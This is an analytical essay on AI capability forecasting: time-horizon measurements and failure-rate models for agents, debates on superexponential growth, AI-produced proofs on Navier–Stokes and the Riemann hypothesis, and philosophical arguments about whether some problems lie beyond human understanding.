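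The models made more errors per turn as they went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to include a chosen share of wrong answers. Even with no wrong answers in the record, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so the length of the text caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they put in more wrong answers. They call this second effect self-conditioning. A model predicts likely text, so mistakes in its earlier turns make further mistakes more likely. The effect was no smaller in larger models of the same type.

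Models that think before answering didn't show the effect. They could also carry out far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, failed at even four additions, while its reasoning counterpart R1 managed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100. (The million-move Tower of Hanoi solution avoided self-conditioning in another way, since each request contained only the current position and the last move.)

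### A constant rate of failure

Most real tasks don't divide into equal steps, but the same idea works with time instead of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, as in radioactive decay, and its 50% horizon is its half-life, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

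This would explain why an AI model that completes one-day tasks half the time completes two-day tasks less often. If it has a 50% chance of getting through each day's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through both. Ord's model also predicts that the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough for such noisy data. The prediction has been less accurate for newer models such as Opus 4.6, for which the ratio was only about 0.1.

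Hamilton (2026) then fitted METR's data with a curve that allows the failure rate to change during a task. In terms of the 50% horizon h, this curve, called a Weibull distribution, is

P = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

The failure rate is constant when k = 1. It falls as the task goes on when k is below 1, so an agent that has got through the early part is less likely to fail in the next minute. Every model had a k below 1. Hamilton estimated k at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people.

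| Task length | Constant rate (k = 1) | k = 0.6 | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-eighth of the 50% horizon | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| Equal to it | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice as long | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Eight times as long | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepts that models probably don't have a constant failure rate after all. He was persuaded by finding that k was clearly below 1 for every model. The correction makes models look better on very long tasks and worse on short ones that need high reliability. A model with a 12-hour horizon can do tasks of about ten minutes with 99% success if its failure rate is constant, but only 37 seconds if k is 0.6. METR's own S-shaped curve fits about as well as the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the Weibull's, so nobody really knows how long a task today's models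 can do with 99% reliability.

Hamilton suggests that people have a lower k because they are better at correcting their errors. Another possible explanation is early quitting, which would also lower k. Epoch AI notes that many of the people METR hired failed because they lacked the expertise or gave up, and that the way METR paid them encouraged quitting early.

### Tasks of the same length differ

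METR's data show only whether each attempt passed, not when it went wrong. The falling failure rate is therefore inferred from comparing long tasks with short ones. Ord had already pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if the failure rate stayed constant within each task.

Suppose a model's half-life is one hour on half the tasks and four hours on the other half. It then completes 48% of two-hour tasks overall. A constant failure rate that matched this result would give 23% success at four hours and 5% at eight. The mixture gives 28% and 13%, because the successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the easier half.

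There is good evidence that METR's tasks are such a mixture. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it passed about a third on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had the same constant failure rate on all of them, its chance of success on each task would be between 40% and 63%. With six attempts per task, it would then get the same result every time on only 3% to 7% of the tasks, but it actually did so on about two-thirds.

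So a 50% horizon mostly reflects which tasks a model can do, and only secondarily how often it slips. Length predicts success because long tasks are more likely to contain something the model can't do. This explanation is closer to the discontinuous view than the chain model is, but it doesn't require a new concept at any particular length.

METR's choice of tasks makes this result more likely, because it in effect leaves out the tasks that the chain model describes best. METR counts a task as long only if nobody could trivially split it into independent pieces, so 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done 1,000 times. The running total that Sinha and colleagues used wouldn't count as long either, because several people could each add up part of the list.

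Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty for the models rose roughly linearly above 30 minutes, but hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. It therefore increased much less from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although each is a tenfold increase in length. If a long task were only a chain of similar short steps, having ten times as many steps should make it considerably harder in both cases.

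### Five explanations for failure

Lawrence Chan, who has worked at METR, sets out five reasons why long tasks might be harder for models in *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*:

- They call for more judgement, because it is less clear what a good result looks like.
- They need more specialised knowledge.
- They have more steps at which a model can slip by chance.
- They take the model into situations unlike its training, or fill its record with mistakes that it goes on to imitate.
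- They require better management of time and other resources.

Chan thinks chance slips are definitely part of the explanation. But a simple version of this account conflicts with the falling failure rate and can't explain why horizons differ so much between subjects. He doubts missing knowledge matters much on METR's tasks, because models know a lot about programming and machine learning, though it may matter for whole jobs.

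The running-total experiment showed that models do imitate their earlier mistakes. That should make the failure rate rise during a task, but the METR data suggest that it falls. Perhaps the models with the longest horizons avoid this effect because they think before they act.

The evidence for poor judgement and poor management is less exact but fits better. Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed attempts by OpenAI's o1 and found that it gave up too early in 16 and planned badly or chose the wrong tool in 6. The older GPT-4's most common failure was repeating actions that didn't work, which happened in 12 of its 31 failed attempts but only 2 of o1's. Models also did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such as those without clear feedback. Even these tasks were marked automatically, so the older suite probably understates how much judgement matters elsewhere.

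### Software that is easy to check

Very large software projects provide the clearest sign that length isn't the main obstacle. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that in March 2026 public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks where the model can easily check its work and needs only ideas already on the internet. Examples include a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. The estimated horizon on these tasks is about 20 times as long as the one on METR's suite, while the post's author had expected it to be only about four times as long. At 90% success, the horizon would be far shorter.

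In this method, the model writes a set of tests, then revises the program until it passes them. A failed test usually reveals a bad decision and the model tries something else, so most mistakes only delay the project, whereas any one of them would be fatal in the chain model. Easy checking also helps during training, because developers can automatically reward a model for correct programs.

The author tried this on two projects that would each take people 3 to 30 working years. After an hour or two of initial human guidance and some later reminders, the models produced what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was low quality. On a hard problem in AI research, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, so they mostly made small adjustments.

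These are one person's estimates, and the post doesn't identify the projects, so nobody can repeat the tests. Still, the contrast is useful. The models did months of work where they could correct themselves and only days where progress depended on choosing the right idea. The author also thinks the models' judgement is improving much more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks.

Everyday work at AI companies seems harder than METR's tasks. The Redwood post puts the time horizon for this work at a third to a half of METR's figure and says the gap doesn't seem to be growing quickly. Naam disagrees in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing from data released by OpenAI that the 80% horizon on real research tasks inside the company grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. His comparison could understate the models'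 progress, since staff may give them harder work as they improve. Even so, METR's chart doesn't provide much evidence about real research, which a forecast for such work needs.

### When each doubling takes less time

A forecaster who extends METR's trend has to decide whether the doubling time will stay the same. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, represents this in a model with a parameter d. If AI research continues at a steady pace, each doubling of the horizon on coding tasks takes d times as long as the one before. Growth is exponential if d is 1, superexponential if d is below 1, and slower than exponential if d is above 1.

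If the first doubling takes 4 months, n doublings take

4 × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d) months

or simply 4n months when d = 1. Four months is close to the recent pace, as the Redwood post puts the doubling time in 2025 at roughly 3.5 months.

| d | Three doublings | Ten doublings | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 11 months | 28 months | after 50 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 40 months | never |
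| 1.08 | 13 months | 58 months | never |

Ten doublings would turn a 12-hour horizon into about 12,300 hours, or six years of full-time work. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, with d below 1, then even infinitely many doublings take a total of only 4/(1 − d) months. That is 50 months at d = 0.92 and less than 27 at d = 0.85.

Small changes in d therefore move the forecasts a lot. When the AI Futures model came out, its default d was 0.92, and it forecast superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at almost all intellectual work) for July 2034. Changing only d, from 0.92 to 1, moved the date to after 2045. Another group of settings, chosen to match an early arrival, had d = 0.85 and gave a date of December 2027. Changing d to 1 in that group moved the date to November 2034.

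The measurements can't yet determine d. After one year, the horizons for d = 0.92 and d = 1.08 would differ by about 40%, while METR's estimates for recent models can often be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. After two years, the horizons would differ almost sevenfold, but both would be far longer than any task in the older suite.

Past growth doesn't settle the question either. METR compared different curves for models released up to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date. Growth has since sped up. This could mean that doublings are getting steadily easier, or that growth switched once to a faster exponential, for instance because developers began training models to reason at length. In Fithian's analysis, each doubling of task length beyond 30 minutes adds about the same amount of difficulty. If the models'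 underlying ability also grows steadily, that suggests a d of about 1 within the range he could study.

### Do longer tasks get easier to add?

The AI Futures Project argues for a d below 1 mainly by assuming that AI will someday be able to do any task a person can, whatever its length, at least 80% of the time. Its 80% horizon would then be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so at some point growth must be faster than exponential.

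Critics object that this argument is circular. It assumes that the current path leads to such an AI, and a skeptic could instead conclude that it doesn't. An AI also doesn't need an infinite horizon to be far more capable than people. A horizon of a million working years would be enough. If a working year has 2,000 hours, exponential growth from 12 hours would reach that horizon in about 27 doublings, which would take about nine years at four months per doubling.

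The formula also produces strange results near its limit. With d = 0.92, a 12-hour horizon would pass 90 billion years in the 49th month. Defenders reply that a very long horizon is less implausible than it sounds, because the AI would get as much time as the person. Given 1,000 years, an AI wouldn't need to be cleverer than an immortal programmer to match what the programmer did in that time. But if the AI needs that long, its long horizon can't by itself speed up research next month.

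A second argument is that general skills carry over to longer tasks. Someone who has learned to plan, keep notes and notice when an approach is failing can use those skills on a project of any length. Going from one-hour to ten-hour tasks may therefore take more new skill than going from one week to ten weeks. Employers make a similar assumption when they use a week's trial to choose someone for a job that lasts years. It is less clear that short trials are a good guide for AI, since models can already pass many of them without being able to do the jobs.

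Large projects also tend to split into parts. Planned Obsolescence observes that several people can't usefully share the fixing of one small bug, but can divide a month's work and nearly always divide a project that takes years. A model that could reliably do two-week tasks might then complete far larger projects, with some copies planning and others carrying out the parts. One of the author's colleagues at METR suggests measuring a task's difficulty by the time a large team would need. If he is right, the horizon measured in one person's working time should begin to grow superexponentially once tasks last longer than a few days, even though the intrinsic difficulty of what models can do is rising no faster than before.

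However, dividing a long task into short ones also takes work. Planned Obsolescence guesses that it might take two months to split a six-month project cleanly enough for people who don't know the whole. Epoch AI points out that every job consists of one-second actions, but nobody thinks a machine that can do each one could run the economy, because choosing the next action depends on everything before it.

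Correcting errors is the strongest reason to expect superexponential growth, and the chain model shows what it would require. Suppose a model slips on 1% of steps but notices and repairs some of the slips. Only the unrepaired ones count, so the horizon in steps is about 0.69 divided by their rate:

| Share of slips repaired | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 69 steps |
| 90% | 693 steps |
| 99% | 6,931 steps |
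| 100% | infinite |

If developers cut the share of slips that go unrepaired by the same factor each year, the horizon still grows exponentially. It grows faster than that only if the factor itself increases each year, and it becomes infinite only if no slip is ever fatal. Sceptics think some slips always will be fatal. For example, an agent can delete its only copy of the data, or misread the instructions in a way that none of its own tests would reveal.

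The Redwood post argues that software with good tests has already entered the superexponential range, because a model can keep noticing and fixing its mistakes. This is plausible for the tasks it describes, but the evidence is a few large projects rather than a series of measured doublings. If a d below 1 depends on easy, reliable checking, it may not apply to research where checking requires an expensive experiment or an expert's opinion.

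Longer tasks in METR's suite are usually also harder. Picking out the shell script from four file names and rewriting a program for a graphics processor differ both in the number of steps and in how hard it is to work out what to do. A rising horizon therefore reflects both fewer fatal slips and a better ability to find hard solutions. If fatal slips are the main limit, steady gains in reliability would make the horizon grow exponentially, as usual. If finding solutions is the limit, the horizon could rise sharply once models can find solutions to every task people can solve, until slips become the limit again.

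The answer will also depend on which tasks METR adds. It is much easier to write a task that takes 1,000 hours because there is a lot to do than one that takes that long because the solution is hard to find. If most of the new long tasks are of the first kind, measured horizons could start doubling faster even if models kept improving at the same rate.

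## What do AI results on unsolved problems show?

AI models have recently solved several famous mathematical problems, including at least one that experts had expected to need new mathematics. A problem's reputation for needing a different kind of ability is therefore poor evidence that better models can't solve it. It is less clear whether the models succeeded by searching more or by finding new concepts, because mathematicians have only begun to understand the longest proofs. People posed all of these problems, and there is much less evidence that AI can choose good questions or build theories.

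### Two tests designed to resist AI

Epoch AI built the FrontierMath benchmark from new problems so that models couldn't recall published answers. The hardest set, Tier 4, contains research-level problems written by professional mathematicians, each with a definite answer that a computer can check. When Epoch released the set in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

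The two scores come from slightly different problem sets, because Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected version in June. The corrections explain little of the gain. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible, the best early model would have solved only about 9% of the rest.

ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is closer to a test of learning. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. When the test was released in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July, and Astra scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

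On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing what stays in the model's context. So Astra probably lost most of its points with the standard harness because it had trouble keeping track of the games, not because it couldn't discover the rules. The setup around the model also made a large difference with the Tower of Hanoi.

A score near zero on these tests was a poor predictor of how long scores would stay that low. But their writers already knew the answers, so success on the tests doesn't show that a model can solve an unsolved problem.

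### What OpenAI proved about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids such as water and air. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must always stay smooth or can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite within a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. The official problem statement accepts any of four proofs. Two would establish that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, and the other two would establish that a fluid can blow up, possibly under a smooth outside force.

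OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, which an unreleased model produced in September 2026, takes the second approach. It proves that for any positive viscosity (internal friction), some smooth force makes a fluid initially at rest blow up in finite time while its total energy stays bounded.

It is easy to write down a flow that speeds up without limit, and then to calculate the force that would cause it:

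outside force = acceleration + pressure gradient − viscous friction

Usually this force becomes infinite too. The hard part is finding a flow for which the terms on the right grow without limit but cancel precisely enough to keep the force smooth.

OpenAI's flow is a spinning column of fluid that gets thinner and faster. Let τ be the time left before the blowup, and let h be a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. Apart from constant factors,

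radius = τ^(1/2), height = τ^(1/2 − h), speed = τ^(−1/2 − h)

The column's volume is proportional to radius² × height, or τ^(3/2 − h). Multiplying by the square of the speed gives an energy proportional to τ^(1/2 − 3h), which falls to zero as τ does. If we ignore the tiny h, each hundredfold drop in the time left makes the column ten times thinner, its flow ten times faster and its energy ten times smaller.

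The hard part is the ring around the column, where the fast flow has to join the calmer fluid outside. Joining them would by itself require an infinite external force, so the proof adds rapid ripples to the ring. The ripples grow by taking energy from the difference in speed between neighbouring layers of fluid, and then viscosity damps them. On average, they move momentum to where the external force would otherwise have to supply it. Repeated corrections reduce the remaining errors until the force is smooth even at the moment of the blowup.

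### How the agents found the proof

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a very large search with some human guidance. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that others had solved two Millennium problems, the company set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones. On Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that fluid flows always stay smooth and others tried to find a blowup.

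Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem in about 50 hours. They found a blowup, with no outside force, for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The staff also switched to a newer version of the model when it became available and used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to pass the most useful ideas between groups.

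The group that succeeded had on the order of 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens, or nearly 800 million for each of the proof's 166 pages. Astra then took 17 hours to write and check a Lean version of the proof. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that the solution cost $6 million to $10 million at OpenAI's prices for its best public model.

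We can't tell from these figures how much the size of the search mattered. OpenAI's account includes no comparison with a smaller group or an older model, and the model, the number of agents and their starting material all changed within a few days. The same effort began on every open Millennium problem and solved one, but OpenAI took agents off the others early, so this wasn't a fair test of whether more computing power would help solve them.

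### Which parts were new?

Mathematicians had been getting closer to finding a blowup for years. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL, told NPR that among the Millennium problems, "everyone agreed that this would be the next one that got solved."

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa in Madrid. While most researchers in the area relied on computer simulations, the two constructed blowups by hand from an infinite series of layers of flow. By 2023 they had made a version of the Euler equations blow up. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force of all the layers was not smooth, which Clay requires it to be. Charles Fefferman, who wrote Clay's statement of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

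OpenAI's proof supplies the smooth force by a different mechanism from earlier constructions. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, explain that the earlier constructions use the flow built so far to amplify the next, finer layer. In OpenAI's proof, the ripples supply momentum that a single collapsing vortex lacks.

The use of ripples also builds on older work. Researchers had already studied how short waves grow on a background flow. Others had used rapid oscillations to produce a chosen average effect, the central idea of a technique called convex integration. OpenAI's paper cites work of both types, although its survey of previous research doesn't mention Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that the proof uses a method similar to one that the mathematicians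 Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had just used on the Euler equations with a force. Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI drew on the pair's unpublished work, and OpenAI denies that it did.

The goal of a blowup with a smooth force already existed, as did many of the ingredients. The agents combined them in a new way and controlled the errors well enough to keep the force smooth. That is a substantial achievement, and Lei and Ren (2026) call it a major advance in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*. But it looks more like the proof of the four-colour theorem, where a huge effort completed a known strategy, than like Galois's work, which changed the question.

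### How firm is the result?

Few mathematicians doubt the theorem, mainly because Lean accepts the formal proof. But Lean checks code, not the written argument, and Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the two differ. In one lemma, for example, the written argument controls a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result needs five. The researchers don't claim that the written argument is wrong, but they argue that the Lean check supports the theorem without guaranteeing that argument.

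According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Clay's rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years. OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

The proof also leaves open the version without an outside force, which Scientific American says is the problem many experts have in mind. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge published a 79-page paper, written with a lot of help from AI, that claims a blowup with no force at all. In late November the paper still lacked a file of numerical data needed to check a key step. The mathematician Terence Tao says in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the paper follows one of the expected strategies,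 computing an approximate solution and then proving that an exact one lies close to it. If the proof holds up, this version will also have been solved with a strategy people already had in mind.

### A proof that taught mathematicians little

Solving the problem did not immediately help mathematicians understand fluids. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR in September that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from OpenAI's proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much", though he thought it could help after serious rewriting. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) reports that five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao had warned that a company with enormous computing power might solve the problem while adding almost nothing to mathematics.

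Lei and Ren have now done some of that rewriting, explaining the construction in two papers totaling more than 280 pages. They claim no original mathematical contribution, but they added a new linear model that makes the core of the vortex easier to understand. People needed weeks to produce a readable account of a proof that the agents found in less than four days.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is stronger evidence than Navier–Stokes that AI can solve problems that seem to need new ideas. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many prime numbers lie below any given number. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the formula's error is as small as it can be.

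In March 2026 Tao said mathematicians were "pretty sure" that a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that he later speculated an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Skilled forecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026.

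On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had made with Anthropic's Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean code, with no readable paper. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day, after volunteers had run several independent checkers. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Clay has not decided whether to award him the prize, because it wrote its rules before AI could do such work.

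Alpöge chose the approach and guided the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, some in areas where Alpöge says he is not an expert, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Alpöge says the argument descends from one that Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem. After a very early look, Tao thinks the new argument uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a set of deep links between number theory and other areas of mathematics.

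This suggests that the proof combines a lot of existing theory in a new way, which was one of the two possibilities Tao raised in March. But nobody has yet extracted its overall strategy, and Alpöge expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary. Until people understand the proof better, we can't tell whether Claude found an important new concept or worked through a huge number of combinations of known ones.

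The failed forecasts don't settle whether harder problems are different in kind either, because a proof could arrive earlier than forecast through faster search or through a concept whose arrival nobody could have predicted. The forecasts do show that even excellent mathematicians are poor judges of how far away such a proof is.

### Hundreds of less famous problems

The most famous results don't show how often models succeed. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, from an unreleased model. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, a tiny fraction of what OpenAI used for Navier–Stokes.

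If each group solved one problem, the success rate would be about 9%. The true rate could be lower, because some manuscripts report only partial progress. Torres (2026) also notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that by mid-November nobody had run the strictest Lean tests on many of the manuscripts. Some of the problems may have been open mainly because few people had tried them.

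AI solved a smaller share of Epoch AI's set of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In a run with a fixed budget, it solved two, or 3%. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the problems and the amounts of effort differed, but in both cases most of the problems remained unsolved.

We could learn more from the failures than from the successes. OpenAI or Epoch could give the same model the problems it failed to solve, with 10 times the computing budget and then 100 times. If it solved more at each step, most of the problems probably needed only a larger search. If it solved almost none of them with the extra computing power and the next model then solved many, the first model must have lacked something that more search couldn't replace. Failures concentrated in particular areas of mathematics, whatever the budget, would also support the view that harder problems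 are different in kind.

### Solving a problem and choosing one

In all these cases, what would count as an answer was clear from the start. Researchers usually have to decide that for themselves, and the evidence that AI can do this kind of research is much weaker. Kirgis and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) by giving agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The team repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

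This was a small study, and developers have since released stronger models. Authors may also be harsh judges of rival approaches to their own question. But the result fits METR's finding in November that models failed to design useful tests for AI systems.

Neither study asked the models to find an important new research question. Mathematical agents do some of this on a small scale, because a long proof requires them to choose what to prove along the way. For example, OpenAI's proof depends on finding the right conditions under which the ripples can supply the missing momentum. Such a step is worthwhile if it leads to the theorem, and Lean can check whether it does, but no program can check whether a new research question is worth years of other people's work.

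There is even less evidence about whether AI can build theories. The Riemann proof may contain the beginnings of a theory, but it is 17 million lines of code, and mathematicians can't yet use it on other problems. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote after its release that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things", and added, "Now the work on RH can begin." The evidence would be clearer if an AI proposed a question or definition that mathematicians took up because it helped them with problems the AI's developers hadn't considered.

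## Are there problems only a more capable mind could pose?

There are probably problems that people would never think to pose without help from a more capable mind. But nobody has shown that any problem would stay beyond people after someone explained it to them. Arguments about superintelligence often fail to distinguish these two kinds of problem. Some critics make a separate argument that computational hardness will stop any AI from getting far ahead of people.

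### Faster, more numerous or better

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three ways for a mind to surpass people. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that divide the work. A quality superintelligence, according to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 5*, can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster than they are at ordinary ones.

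The summary uses the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone working ten times faster than normal would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would be only a little quicker than one. It is much less clear what it would mean to be ten times better in quality.

Bostrom estimates that electronic components can run about ten million times faster than neurons. If a method takes 2ⁿ steps on a problem of size n, that speed-up lets it handle problems only 23 units larger in the same time. Ten million copies sharing the work would gain no more than that. The obvious resolution proof for the pigeonhole puzzle with 100 holes takes on the order of 2¹⁰⁰ steps. A machine doing a billion steps a second would still need about four million years to finish it after being sped up ten million times. A shortened version of Stephen Cook's proof, which adds new definitions,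 has only about 2.5 million clauses, which any laptop can handle.

So one mind can be better in quality than another at a family of problems if it has a method whose required computation grows more slowly as the problems get larger. This advantage can disappear as soon as it shares the method with the other mind. Bostrom makes a related point about three kinds of superintelligence. They differ in direct reach because they are good at different tasks, but each could eventually build the others, so their indirect reach is the same.

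### Are some ideas closed to people?

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that people may never solve some problems, however long they work on them. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to any property or theory that its ways of forming concepts don't allow it to grasp. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and people can grasp things that monkeys can't. Human brains evolved too, so McGinn saw no reason to expect people to grasp everything.

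McGinn's main example was how the brain produces consciousness. People know their experiences by introspection and brain cells by observation, and they can't learn about either one by the method they use for the other. He concluded that neither method can lead to a concept that explains the link, although he thought the explanation was some ordinary natural property of the brain.

If he is right, consciousness is a problem that people can pose but not solve. A question that people couldn't pose would be a more extreme case, and nobody could give an example. The closest we can get is an example from another species. A chimpanzee can't wonder whether there are infinitely many primes, and doesn't know it is missing anything.

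Bostrom similarly speculates, in a passage quoted in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*, that philosophers may have made slow progress on their oldest problems because the human cortex is poorly suited to philosophy. But slow progress is weak evidence that a problem is beyond human minds. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and the proof used concepts that nobody had in Fermat's time.

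AI could provide better evidence of closure if it kept producing correct predictions or working machines, and experts still couldn't learn the ideas behind them after years of patient teaching. But Lei and Ren needed only weeks to write a readable account of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Nobody yet understands the overall strategy of the Riemann proof, but mathematicians have had very little time to study it.

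### People as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks cognitive closure is impossible. He set out his view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), which *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes at length, and in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch* (2022). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Given enough time and memory, a human brain can run any program that any computer can run.
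2. Every other mind is also a physical system that a program could reproduce.
3. The hardware of two minds can therefore differ only in speed and memory, and people can add to both.
4. Understanding requires only the right program, with no special ingredient.
5. People already have a program that can create explanations of any sort.
6. People can therefore understand anything that any other mind can.

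Deutsch expects AI to arrive in a single "jump to universality", after which there is no higher level to reach. In 2011 he wrote that improving chatbots would not lead to AI. Language models learn by imitating human text, and some have now proved theorems that experts expected to need new mathematics, so imitation has led further than he seems to have expected. He could still answer that proving a given theorem is different from creating an explanation.

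### From computing to explaining

The first step is the best supported, because Turing showed that one machine can run every program. But his result doesn't limit how long a program might take. Deutsch accepts this, and told Patel that some travelling salesman problems would take anyone longer than the age of the universe to solve.

Universality helps if people have the other mind's program, since they can run it on a computer with little overhead. Without that program, they have to use their own methods, which may take exponentially longer. For example, resolution can refute every formula that extended resolution can, but some of its proofs are exponentially longer.

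Running a program also isn't the same as understanding what it does. One objector in the discussion of Deutsch's book uses John Searle's "Chinese room", in which someone follows written rules for replying in Chinese without understanding a word. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern imagines an ant with billions of years and galaxies full of notebooks. The ant might eventually work out human civilisation, but the understanding would be in the notebooks, not the ant.

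Deutsch can reply that people could connect the extra memory directly to their brains. The same objector accepts that a gradually upgraded version of himself might come to understand anything, but doubts that this future self could explain it all to him as he is now. He says that as a small child he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic without any idea why he was doing it. Patel also doubts that people can expand their memory and speed as easily as Deutsch assumes.

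The fifth step is the weakest. A universal computer runs programs that someone gives it, but an explainer has to come up with new ideas. No theorem shows that a universal program for doing this exists, or that people have it.

A defender of Deutsch who writes as alanf asks what could limit understanding besides memory and speed. The best answer is the search for ideas. A program that tried every possible set of definitions for the ten-hole pigeonhole puzzle would never finish. This is strictly a limit of speed, as Deutsch says, but no possible increase in speed would remove it. A mind that searched better could find the definitions at once.

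### Deutsch's best reply

Deutsch's strongest reply is that people can understand something without being able to compute it. He told Patel that if the laws of physics included a function that no program can calculate, physicists would write it as f(x) and could still work out its properties, even though they couldn't predict its values.

Some calculations take too long to carry out, but that doesn't always stop people from understanding the result. A student can follow the proof that no program computes the Busy Beaver function for every number of states in a few minutes, even though the function itself can't be computed. By counting the squares of each colour, someone can see why dominoes can't cover a 1000 × 1000 chessboard with two opposite corners removed, without trying any arrangements. People can also change methods, as when someone thought of adding definitions to the resolution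 proof system.

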